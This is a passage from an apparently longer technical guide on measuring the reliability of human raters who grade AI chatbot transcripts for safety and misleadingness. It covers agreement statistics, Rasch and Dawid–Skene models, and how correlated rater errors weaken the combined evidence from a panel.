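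*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of statistic for the same ratings. The study tested a safety layer, a separate system that watches a chatbot's conversation and steps in when the user may be at risk. Five psychologists read 662 simulated conversations and marked each user turn as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. For whole conversations, alpha was 0.79 and AC1 was 0.80. They are close because all three labels were common, with 163 conversations labelled safe, 283 self-harm and 216 harm to others. For single turns, alpha fell to 0.60 while AC1 rose to 0.88. The conversations averaged about fourteen turns, and even a risky one can consist mostly of safe turns, so the psychologists agreed on many easy cases. They agreed less on when the risk began. Where more than one of them saw a risk, they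 placed its start at the same turn in 61% of conversations and more than one turn apart in 25%.

The same psychologists agreed much less about the chatbot than about the user. Alpha was 0.43 for whether the chatbot had responded in proportion to the risk and 0.30 for whether it had kept its rapport with the user. These two figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 74 conversations. Still, a safety team usually wants ratings of the model, and this study's reliability for those ratings is at the lower end.

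The largest recent set of harm ratings on a five-point scale comes from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026). Professional red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful outputs, wrote 726 prompts, which the researchers sent to eight models in two rounds. Seventeen raters graded the first round and twelve the second, producing 82,256 grades from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

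| Model | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 | Grades of 1 | Grades of 2 | Grades of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% | 14% | 5% |

Raters were almost equally reliable on the two models as measured by AC2, but not as measured by alpha. Alpha showed excellent agreement on GPT-4o, but for GPT-5 it fell far below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Alpha is low for GPT-5 because its grades cluster at the bottom of the scale, so pairing them at random would already produce close matches, and raters agreed little more than that. AC2 stays high because a 1 and a 2 count as near agreement.

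Skew can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o received an even larger share of 1s. Its grades were more sharply divided, with few 2s and more 4s and 5s, which suggests that its harmful replies were easier to recognise. Outright refusals, which are easy to grade, also accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's grades but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. For a team that wants to know which of GPT-5's replies were harmful, alpha is the better warning that a single grade isn't enough to tell.

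Ford and colleagues also report 64% exact agreement for Claude 3.5, but it is unclear what this figure measures. Since 89% of that model's grades were 1s, and two raters can only disagree if at least one gives a different grade, pairs of raters must have matched at least 79% of the time. The 64% must therefore measure something other than pairwise agreement on these grades alone. It may be the share of replies on which every rater agreed, or it may count refusals as a separate grade.

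### Strict raters and low reliability

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 replies by four language models to invented users with mental health problems. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists graded every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. The pooled ICC was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variance in grades came from differences between replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raised the pooled ICC to 0.525.

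The raters disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. Grades differed from the three raters' mean by an average of about 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. The difference is statistically significant but only 0.14 points. Such variation between subjects isn't surprising in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though the clinicians had met the patients.

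The worst factor was "boundaries" (how clearly a reply explains the limits of what an AI can do), with an ICC of 0.087 and an alpha of −0.203. A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative, even if raters don't put the replies in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They don't contradict each other about which replies are better, but their grades for each reply differ by two points. If grades were paired at random from the whole pool, half the pairs would match. The observed disagreement is therefore twice the expected disagreement, and alpha is −1.

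One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 for boundaries to 92% of the replies, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A graded 4. The small positive ICC suggests that the raters' orderings were weakly alike, but Rater C's grades carry almost no information about how the replies differ because nearly all of them are the same.

A statistical model can estimate each rater's strictness and separate it from the differences between transcripts. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, using conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The dialogues were between people, but researchers use them to test methods of evaluating AI recommenders. 124 crowd workers gave 1,053 assessments of 200 dialogues, each covering 18 qualities on a five-point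 scale. A one-way model, which treats every difference between raters as random error, gave an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. A model with a separate term for each rater's strictness gave ICCs from 0.12 (for how human the recommender seemed) to 0.30 (for accuracy and satisfaction). Averaging about five raters raised the range to 0.41 to 0.69.

Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness had hidden a real signal. Their formulas don't support such a large effect. The second model estimates the variance due to strictness but then puts it back into the denominator:

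reliability = dialogue variance / (dialogue variance + rater variance + random variance)

The one-way model combines the last two terms, so the two methods should give nearly the same answer. They do for transparency, where both give 0.22. The zeros for the other qualities are more likely to come from a failure in fitting the one-way model than from differences in how strictly raters grade. Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't depend on either model, ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 and supports the higher figures. So a single crowd worker's grade carried a little information about a dialogue.

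Removing strictness from the denominator as well would raise the reliability further. Whether a team should do so depends on how it uses the grades. A constant gap between raters doesn't change the ranking of transcripts that every rater has graded, but it matters a great deal when the team is interpreting a single 4 from an unknown rater.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a yes/no judgement has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability *a*, whether the right answer is yes or no. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 2a(1 − a).

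If the raters tend to err together, the probability that both are wrong rises from (1 − a)² to (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a), where ρ is the error correlation. Subtracting this from one rater's total error rate, 1 − a, leaves the probability that only that rater is wrong, which is a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). Either of the two could be the one who is wrong, so:

disagreement = 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

At an agreement rate of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, raters disagree 26% of the time. Solving for *a* gives a different accuracy for each value of ρ. The last column shows the posterior after one rater says "yes, this is misleading", starting from the team's usual prior of 10%.

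| Error correlation (ρ) | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Credence after one "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5.5 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0.48 | 50% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the raters are no better than a coin toss, yet they agree 74% of the time because their errors coincide. The equation also has a second solution for each ρ, so raters who are right only 15% of the time and err independently would agree on 74% of cases too. A team usually has good reason to think that its raters do better than chance, but that reason has to be something other than their agreement.

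The spread in OpenAI's agreement figures matters less than the unknown correlation between raters' errors, ρ. If errors are independent, 71% agreement implies an accuracy of 82% and a likelihood ratio of 4.7, while 77% implies an accuracy of 87% and a ratio of 6.5. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 changes the ratio by more than the difference between those two ratios. The agreement rate alone can't determine both accuracy and ρ, so measuring ρ requires other evidence.

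Deriving accuracy from agreement also assumes that raters are equally accurate on misleading and non-misleading transcripts. The raters in the running example agree on 72.5% of their flags, within OpenAI's range, but they miss 35% of misleading transcripts. A "no" from one of them therefore has a ratio of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for independent raters who are 85% accurate on both kinds. A team that relied on agreement alone would put too much trust in the transcripts its raters had passed.

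### Is there a right answer to disagree with?

All of this arithmetic treats a transcript as either misleading or not, and disagreement among raters as error in judging which. At least some disagreement clearly is error rather than a distinct point of view. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then discarded the ratings of 19 of them for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

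The rest of that study supports a different interpretation. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately recruited raters from different age and ethnic groups in the United States and had each of them judge all 350 conversations. They treat differences between raters as diversity that a data set should record rather than average away. In 34% of the conversations, most raters disagreed with a safety expert's label. With 104 remaining raters per conversation, independent random slips would rarely decide the majority. The disagreement was also mostly in one direction. Experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%.

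Such a steady difference must come from something the two groups don't share. The experts may have noticed dangers that ordinary readers miss, which would mean the crowd made a shared error, or they may have applied a stricter standard, since they also write the guidelines for raters. We can't tell which explanation is right from the votes alone, and Aroyo and colleagues concede that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

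Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists after the grading and argue that their disagreement was principled. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive people away. Rater C stressed the user's cultural context and gave high grades for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. On this account, the average of their grades matches nobody's clinical judgement, and more training would only teach the psychiatrists to conform.

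The interviews are good evidence that Rater C had a reason for giving so many 2s, but weaker evidence that reasons explain most of the disagreement. People can come up with reasons for their grades afterwards, and a steady gap between raters can also arise because some grade more strictly than others. Each psychiatrist graded each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was random error.

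The pattern of disagreement is also inconclusive. Ford and colleagues found that their raters mostly differed by one step, especially between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and attributed this to ambiguity in the models' replies rather than random error. But under the model of perceived severity, small random errors around a shared cut-point would also produce mostly one-step differences.

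A clearer rubric sometimes helps raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write specific criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters who weren't experts in the field then reached substantial agreement. This is some evidence that disagreement about such replies isn't inevitable. Non-experts may also find it easier to agree, because they have no clinical philosophy of their own that could conflict with the criteria.

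### When one rater sees two reasonable answers

Raters can also be undecided because more than one answer seems right, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. This happens when the item lacks context or the rubric defines its subject too loosely. For example, a rule that a transcript is misleading if it leaves a reasonable user with a false belief about "something that matters to them" doesn't specify how much it has to matter. A rater could fairly answer yes or no about a transcript that gets a minor delivery date wrong.

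Most rating tasks make people choose one answer anyway. Guerdan and colleagues compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters select every answer they find reasonable. They prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers apply. The following two groups of raters illustrate the problem:

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Group 1 | Group 2 |
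|---|---|---|
| Only "misleading" | 40% | 20% |
| Only "not misleading" | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 0% | 40% |

If the undecided members of Group 2 split evenly when forced to choose, both groups answer "misleading" 40% of the time, even though 60% of Group 2 and only 40% of Group 1 find "misleading" a reasonable description. If the undecided members all chose "not misleading", Group 2's figure would fall to 20% with no change in its members' beliefs. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

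This matters when a team uses human ratings to choose an autograder. An autograder and a human may accept the same answers as reasonable but tend to pick different ones when forced to choose, so they seem to disagree. They may also seem to agree because they pick the same answer, even though they differ on which others are reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* found that an autograder selected by forced-choice agreement could perform up to 31% worse than one selected with response sets. That comparison treats response sets as the proper standard, which is reasonable for a loose rubric but would make little difference where each item has one clear answer.

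### Rewording the claim

If raters disagree because they apply different standards, the sentence "this reply is harmful" is incomplete. A team can update its belief about whether the reply is harmful only once it has said which standard applies or whose judgement counts.

Naming the standard is often the simpler fix. Raters A and C disagreed about whether replies respected the proper boundaries for an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help, whereas Rater C required an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI. The psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a given reply did either. A team could therefore replace the vague claim with two specific ones, "the reply suggests professional help" and "the reply says that it comes from an AI", and use raters' error rates to update its belief in each. The team would still have to decide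 which of them matters, since it couldn't settle that by collecting more grades.

For a claim such as "this reply is offensive", the team may want to know how people react to the reply. It can then ask what share of the adults who use this chatbot would judge the reply offensive, and spread its credence over the possible values from 0 to 100%. A rater who says no is one member of that population, so their answer is evidence about the other members rather than a mistake.

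Suppose the team initially considers every share equally likely, and seven out of ten randomly chosen users judge the reply offensive. Its best estimate of the share is then 67%, and its credence that more than half of all users would agree is 89%. If 700 out of 1,000 users say the same, the estimate is very close to 70%, and the team can be almost certain of a majority. More raters make the team surer that the share is about 70%, whereas under the factual reading, many independent and reasonably accurate raters would drive its credence that the reply is offensive towards 0 or 1.

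The new claim requires raters who resemble the population, so three American-trained psychiatrists can't support a claim about users in general. Even the raters in the DICES study would need reweighting, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers from each demographic group rather than matching each group's share of the country. Slips still count as errors. If 10% of users would sincerely object to a reply, and raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, about 18% of the answers will be objections (9% from people who object and 9% by mistake). A team that treated all disagreement as sincere would estimate the share of users who object at nearly twice its true value.

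The team also has to decide how large a share is too large, and that choice can change its verdict on a system. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a content moderator may want to remove anything toxic under at least one reasonable interpretation. Areias and colleagues were similarly cautious, labelling a conversation risky if even one psychologist saw a risk. Under that rule, 84% of the conversations the safety layer flagged for harm to others were correctly flagged. When they required a majority of the psychologists, the figure fell to 55%, because fewer conversations counted as risky. For self-harm, where the psychologists disagreed less, changing the rule made almost no difference.

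## How can raters' habits and error rates be estimated without an answer key?

Most teams have too few transcripts of known status to count each rater's mistakes directly, but they can learn a good deal from ordinary grades if several people graded the same transcripts. A rater whose grades are usually a point above everyone else's is probably strict, and one whose flags rarely match anyone else's is probably careless.

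The many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, estimates how strict each rater is. The Dawid–Skene model estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which is that rater's version of the table in the running example.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A "facet" is anything that affects a grade, such as the output, the criterion or the rater. For each pair of neighbouring grades, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher one. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use:

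log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = q − c − s − tₖ

Here q is the quality of the output, c is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and s is the rater's strictness. The last term, tₖ, is the threshold for moving up from grade k − 1 to grade k, and each rater has their own set of thresholds. The logarithm is natural, so adding 0.69 to the right-hand side doubles the odds of the higher grade.

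Strict raters give lower grades on their scale, where high grades are good, but higher grades in the running example, where high grades are bad. If m is how misleading the transcript is, the right-hand side becomes m + s − c − tₖ. The sign of s is easy to get wrong. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the model to hate speech, again with high grades for bad content, but keeps the minus sign, so its "severe" raters are the ones reluctant to call a comment hateful.

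Suppose a rater grades exactly one point more harshly than an ordinary rater, giving a 4 whenever the ordinary rater would give a 3. A 4 from this rater is equivalent to an ordinary 3, so its likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.33, and the team's credence rises from 10% to 13% instead of 28%. This rater gives a 5 whenever an ordinary rater would give a 4 or a 5, so that 5 has the same likelihood ratio as an ordinary flag, 4.3.

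In the Rasch model, strictness (s) changes the odds of each step up the scale instead of moving every grade by a fixed amount. Suppose s is 0.69, which doubles the odds of each grade against the one below it. To find this rater's probabilities, the team multiplies each row of the running table by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then rescales it to add up to 1. The rater's average grade is about 1.2 points higher than an ordinary rater's. They give a 4 to 32% of misleading transcripts and 25% of the others, a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as before. But they give a 5 to 55% and 25% respectively, a ratio of only 2.2. If the rater behaves this way, subtracting a point works well for their 4s but treats their 5s as about twice as strong as they are.

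A team can convert the fitted model's estimates back into grades. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essay marking, does this with a "fair average", an essay's expected grade from a rater of average strictness.

The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. Suppose two raters have zero strictness and grade on one criterion, with c set to 0. The first has thresholds of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the second has thresholds twice as far apart. If a transcript has m = 2, the first rater has a 45% chance of giving it a 5, and the second only 9%. The model represents centrality this way: the second rater's outer thresholds are so far out that they rarely give a 5 or a 1. A 5 from the second rater is therefore stronger evidence that m is 2 rather than 0, with a likelihood ratio of 23, compared with 13 for a 5 from the first.

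Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. They write at one point that raters who avoid the extremes have closely spaced thresholds, but the formula implies that these raters' thresholds are widely spaced.

Thresholds can also show that a scale isn't working. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models to grade social media comments, the thresholds for the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanising language came out in the wrong order, so that a higher answer sometimes had a lower threshold than the answer below it. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so an agreement statistic alone would not have exposed the problem.

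### Does correcting for strictness change which model looks best?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the Rasch model on grades that OpenAI had collected for a study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters graded summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most of the 19 summarisers were language models trained in different ways. The others were people and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

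For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because the ratings were skewed, with most raters giving many 7s. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

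T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and even the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some summarisers had looked good only because lenient raters graded them.

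The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater lowered every summariser's average by a similar amount, and correcting for strictness should have changed the ranking very little. A simpler model with no terms for raters also moved a human-feedback model from third place to second, so part of the change did not come from correcting for strictness. Another possible cause is that the study fitted a separate model to each summariser's grades, after a joint model proved impossible to estimate. Scores from separate fits are comparable only if their scales are tied together, for example by holding each rater's strictness fixed, but here the same rater's estimated strictness varied from one summariser to the next. The study describes its results as a proof of concept, and the new ranking shouldn't be treated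 as more than that.

The correction matters most when different raters grade different models. Suppose higher grades mean worse behaviour, and a rater who grades one point more harshly than an ordinary rater gives all of model A's transcripts an average of 3.0, while an ordinary rater gives model B's an average of 2.5. Model A looks worse, but an ordinary rater would have given it about 2.0.

Correcting for strictness also leaves plenty of random error. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to eight people's grades of 1,600 AI-written summaries on a five-point scale. Its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 points on individual grades. If the grades for one summary are far from what the raters' strictness predicts, something else is making them disagree, and the summary deserves a closer look.

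The standard model assumes that each rater is equally strict with every output and at all times, and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews extensions that relax these assumptions and focuses on raters who change as they work through a batch. Many models also assume that strictness follows a single bell curve across raters. That would be wrong if, say, two companies had trained their raters to different standards. Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, let raters fall into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

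### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's confusion matrix directly, without assuming that the rater's errors follow from strictness and thresholds. For yes/no flags, the matrix is determined by the rater's sensitivity and specificity. Pullin and colleagues apply the model to five dentists who looked for decay in the same few thousand X-rays. Four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was very accurate on decayed teeth but less so on healthy ones. On 789 X-rays, the fifth dentist was the only one to report decay.

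If the team knew every rater's confusion matrix, it could find its credence for each true state from Bayes' rule:

P(state | grades) ∝ P(state) × P(A's grade | state) × P(B's grade | state) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the team calculates the right-hand side for each state and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio from each rater's own table, and it assumes that the ratings are independent of each other given the true state.

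The team could count each rater's errors if it knew the true states, but it needs the error rates to work those out. Dawid and Skene solved this problem with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate a credence for each transcript. The maximisation step uses those credences to re-estimate the error rates and the share of transcripts that are misleading.

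Suppose three raters each read six transcripts that a tester picked because they looked suspicious. The starting credence for each transcript is the share of raters who flagged it.

| Transcript | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Starting credence | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | flag | flag | pass | 67% | 90% | 100% |
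| 3 | flag | pass | flag | 67% | 71% | 0% |
| 4 | pass | pass | flag | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | pass | pass | flag | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The starting credences add up to 3, so the team expects three misleading transcripts and three others. Rater A flagged transcripts 1, 2 and 3, whose credences add up to 2.33, so A's estimated sensitivity is 2.33/3, or 78%. The team expects the other 0.67 of A's three flags to be false. Dividing 0.67 by the three transcripts expected not to be misleading gives A an estimated false-flag rate of 22%. The same estimates are 56% and 11% for Rater B, and 78% and 56% for Rater C.

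A flag therefore has a ratio of 3.5 from A, 5 from B and 1.4 from C. A pass has a ratio of 0.29 from A and 0.5 from B or C. The prior odds are 1, because the team expects half the transcripts to be misleading. Transcript 2 now has odds of 3.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 8.75, or a probability of 90%, and transcript 3 has odds of 3.5 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 2.45, or 71%. A majority vote would give both the same result, since each has two flags. The model gives transcript 3 a lower probability because C flags many transcripts that nobody else flags.

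If the team keeps repeating the two steps, the estimates go to extremes. B is estimated to make no errors, the credence for transcript 3 slowly falls to 0, and the credences for all six transcripts end up at 0 or 1, which is more certainty than six transcripts can justify.

Dawid–Skene does much better with more data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares it with majority voting on data sets with known answers. On one with 39 raters and 108 items, majority voting got 21% of items wrong and Dawid–Skene 12%. On another, with 164 raters and 800 items, the error rates were 10% and 7%.

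The final credences are more useful than yes/no verdicts. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dawid–Skene model to score AI systems from human ratings. It averages the credences without first rounding each one to the most likely answer. After one round of the example, the average credence that a transcript is misleading is 49%. Rounding first would give a similar result in this case, three misleading transcripts out of six (50%), but it would treat transcript 3's 71% as being as certain as transcript 1's 96%.

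### Bayesian versions

The false certainty in the example is common with EM. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Pullin and colleagues' software puts a prior on each confusion matrix, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings for each true state, 60% of them correct.

We can work out the effect on Rater B by taking the final column of the table as the truth. B flagged both misleading transcripts and none of the other four. With the imaginary ratings added, B's sensitivity is (4.8 + 2)/(8 + 2) = 68% and B's rate of false flags is 3.2/(8 + 4) = 27%. The ratio for one of B's flags is then about 2.5, whereas EM made it infinite. The full Bayesian calculation also averages over the team's uncertainty about which transcripts are misleading.

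Pullin and colleagues reanalyse Dawid and Skene's own data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale before surgery. The Bayesian version left almost no doubt about the correct category for 40 patients. For one of the other five, it gave a 40% chance of the first category and a 60% chance of the second. EM-style estimation gave broadly the same results but was overconfident.

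The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters resemble each other to some extent and estimates how much. It pulls the estimates for each rater towards the group average, which helps most with raters who have graded only a few transcripts.

### Some transcripts are harder than others

The basic Dawid–Skene model assumes that a rater is as likely to catch a subtle deception as a blatant one. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add three properties of the item. The probability that a rater gives the correct answer becomes:

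g + (1 − g) × logistic[v × (a − d)]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The rater's ability, a, has separate values for misleading transcripts and other transcripts, and d is the transcript's difficulty. The multiplier v, called discrimination, sets how sharply the result depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Finally, g is the chance of answering correctly by guessing.

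With v = 1 and g = 0, a rater with an ability of 1.73 is right 85% of the time on a transcript of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1.73, and 22% at difficulty 3. Accuracy below 50% makes sense for a transcript that cites a convincing invented study, because careful reading may make a rater more likely to believe the study.

Han and colleagues compared 18 versions of the model on two sets of data, the dental X-rays and about 3,000 pairs of sentences that crowd workers had judged. They used each fitted model to simulate new ratings and checked whether these resembled the real ones. Only three versions passed on the X-rays, and all three allowed for item difficulty. Dawid–Skene failed because it predicted too few unanimous votes, as one would expect if some items are easy for everyone. On the sentence pairs, no version reproduced the pattern of votes per item well, but those with difficulty came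 closer than Dawid–Skene, so difficulty is still worth including.

More detailed rater models also need more data. *AGORA* (2026) notes that a Dawid–Skene matrix with K true classes and K grades has K(K − 1) free probabilities, which is 20 per rater on a five-point scale. The running example has only two true states, so there are eight per rater. A Rasch model needs one number for each rater's strictness and a few more if thresholds vary. *AGORA* also notes that Dawid–Skene is the wrong model if true quality is continuous, as the severity of a misleading transcript may well be.

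### What the data must contain

The transcripts that raters grade must overlap so that the team can separate raters' habits from differences between transcripts. Suppose Raters A and B grade one batch of transcripts and give it an average of 3, while Raters C and D grade another and give it an average of 2. The first batch may be more misleading, or A and B may be stricter. The team can't tell which from these grades, because in the Rasch formula it could raise m by 1 for every transcript in the first batch and lower s by 1 for A and B without changing any predicted grade. Collecting more grades within each group wouldn't help. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output but warn that this isn't enough unless the raters are also linked across outputs. The link can be indirect, for example through a fifth rater who grades part of both batches.

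Dawid–Skene also needs at least three raters on the same transcripts. Two raters who each flag or pass a transcript can produce four patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers. But the team has five unknowns: the share of misleading transcripts, and a sensitivity and specificity for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three raters are enough in general, provided that they have graded enough transcripts in common and that their grades depend on the true state. With four raters, there are fifteen numbers and nine unknowns, and the team can use the surplus to check the assumption that raters' errors are independent. The estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption fails.

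Even then, two solutions fit the data equally well. In the example above, the second solution is that transcripts 3 to 6 are the misleading ones and B flags only honest transcripts. Han and colleagues exclude such reversed solutions by requiring every rater to flag true cases more often than non-cases. That is usually reasonable, but it would be a mistake if some raters deliberately gave wrong answers.

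How many transcripts each rater should grade depends on what the team wants to know. Among transcripts with the same true state, grades in the running example have a standard deviation of about 1.2. If two raters grade the same 50 transcripts, the team can estimate the gap between their average grades to within about 0.23 of a point (one standard error), so a rater who grades a full point too harshly will stand out. Estimating sensitivity takes far more grading. If 10% of transcripts are misleading, a rater who grades 100 will see only about ten of them. Even if the team knew which ten they were, an estimated sensitivity of 65% would have a standard error of 15 percentage points.

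Transcripts of known status show which of two mirror-image solutions is right, link raters who have no other transcripts in common, and let the team count errors directly. If the team chooses them so that half are misleading, it needs far fewer transcripts to measure sensitivity. They can also make up for having too few raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene with just two language models as raters, and set its starting error rates from 400 items that people had labelled. With only two raters, many sets of error rates fit the data equally well, so the result must depend heavily on those labels. Holding the 400 answers fixed throughout would have been safer, because EM can drift away from its starting values.

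### What the raters jointly treat as the truth

Both models use only the grades. They infer the true state from agreement among raters, so they can detect an error only when a rater disagrees with the others. Han and colleagues say their model infers "consensus categories", which is a more accurate name than "truth".

Suppose 10% of transcripts are misleading, 6% because of false statements and 4% because of omissions. Every rater flags 80% of the transcripts with false statements. But their instructions don't mention omissions, so they flag only 15% of those transcripts, the same rate as for honest ones. Dawid–Skene therefore can't distinguish the transcripts with omissions from the honest ones. It will estimate that 6% of transcripts are misleading and that raters catch 80% of them, when the true figures are 10% and 54%. The model will still fit the data perfectly, and adding raters with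 the same instructions would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

Strictness has the same limitation. Raising s by 1 for every rater and lowering m by 1 for every transcript doesn't change the predicted grades, so analysts usually fix the raters' average strictness at zero. Each rater's strictness is then measured relative to the other raters. If the whole pool is too harsh, the estimates of m will be too high.

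A reference set can carry the same bias. Sachdeva and Boudol placed their nine language models on a human scale by fixing the scores of 70 comments, each of which more than 200 people had graded. This shows how strict each model is compared with people, but not whether people were right about the comments. To expose a shared bias, the team needs transcripts it can classify without relying on raters' opinions, for example because it planted an omission or checked the model's claims against records. If raters flagged only 15% of the planted omissions, that would reveal the bias.

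These methods also do harm when there is no single correct answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), whose data include safety ratings of chatbot conversations, warns that models such as Dawid–Skene erase the information in genuine disagreement. The team should keep the raw counts when a claim is about what share of users would object to a reply.

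## How does correlation between raters change the update?

Correlation between raters weakens their combined evidence when it remains among transcripts with the same true state. This is the error correlation (ρ). Agreement that arises only because raters recognise the same true state does no harm. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) defines correlation in this way for a language model that judges the same item several times. A team that instead used the correlation across all transcripts would discount raters even if they shared no errors. It would also discount good raters more than bad ones, because raters who can tell misleading transcripts from the others agree more.

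### A formula for equally correlated raters

Kahn's model covers experts whose errors are correlated as well as independent ones. Suppose each rater has a signal x, which is positive if the transcript seems misleading to them and negative if it doesn't. In Kahn's model, this is the rater's log-odds minus the prior log-odds. The signal follows a normal curve with mean μ for misleading transcripts and −μ for the others, and its standard deviation is σ in both cases. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other and taking the logarithm gives the evidence from one rater:

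log likelihood ratio = 2μx / σ²

Now take N equally good raters, with the same error correlation ρ between any two of them. Because the raters are interchangeable, the team needs only the sum of their signals, S. This sum has a mean of Nμ or −Nμ. Its variance includes N individual variances and a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of raters:

variance of S = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

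Putting this mean and variance into the one-rater formula gives:

log likelihood ratio = (2μ / σ²) × S / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

To combine ratings from N raters with correlation ρ, the team adds up their log likelihood ratios and divides the total by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which equals 1 if the raters are independent. The panel therefore supplies, on average, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] times as much evidence as one rater. This multiple is the effective number of raters.

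| Raters on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
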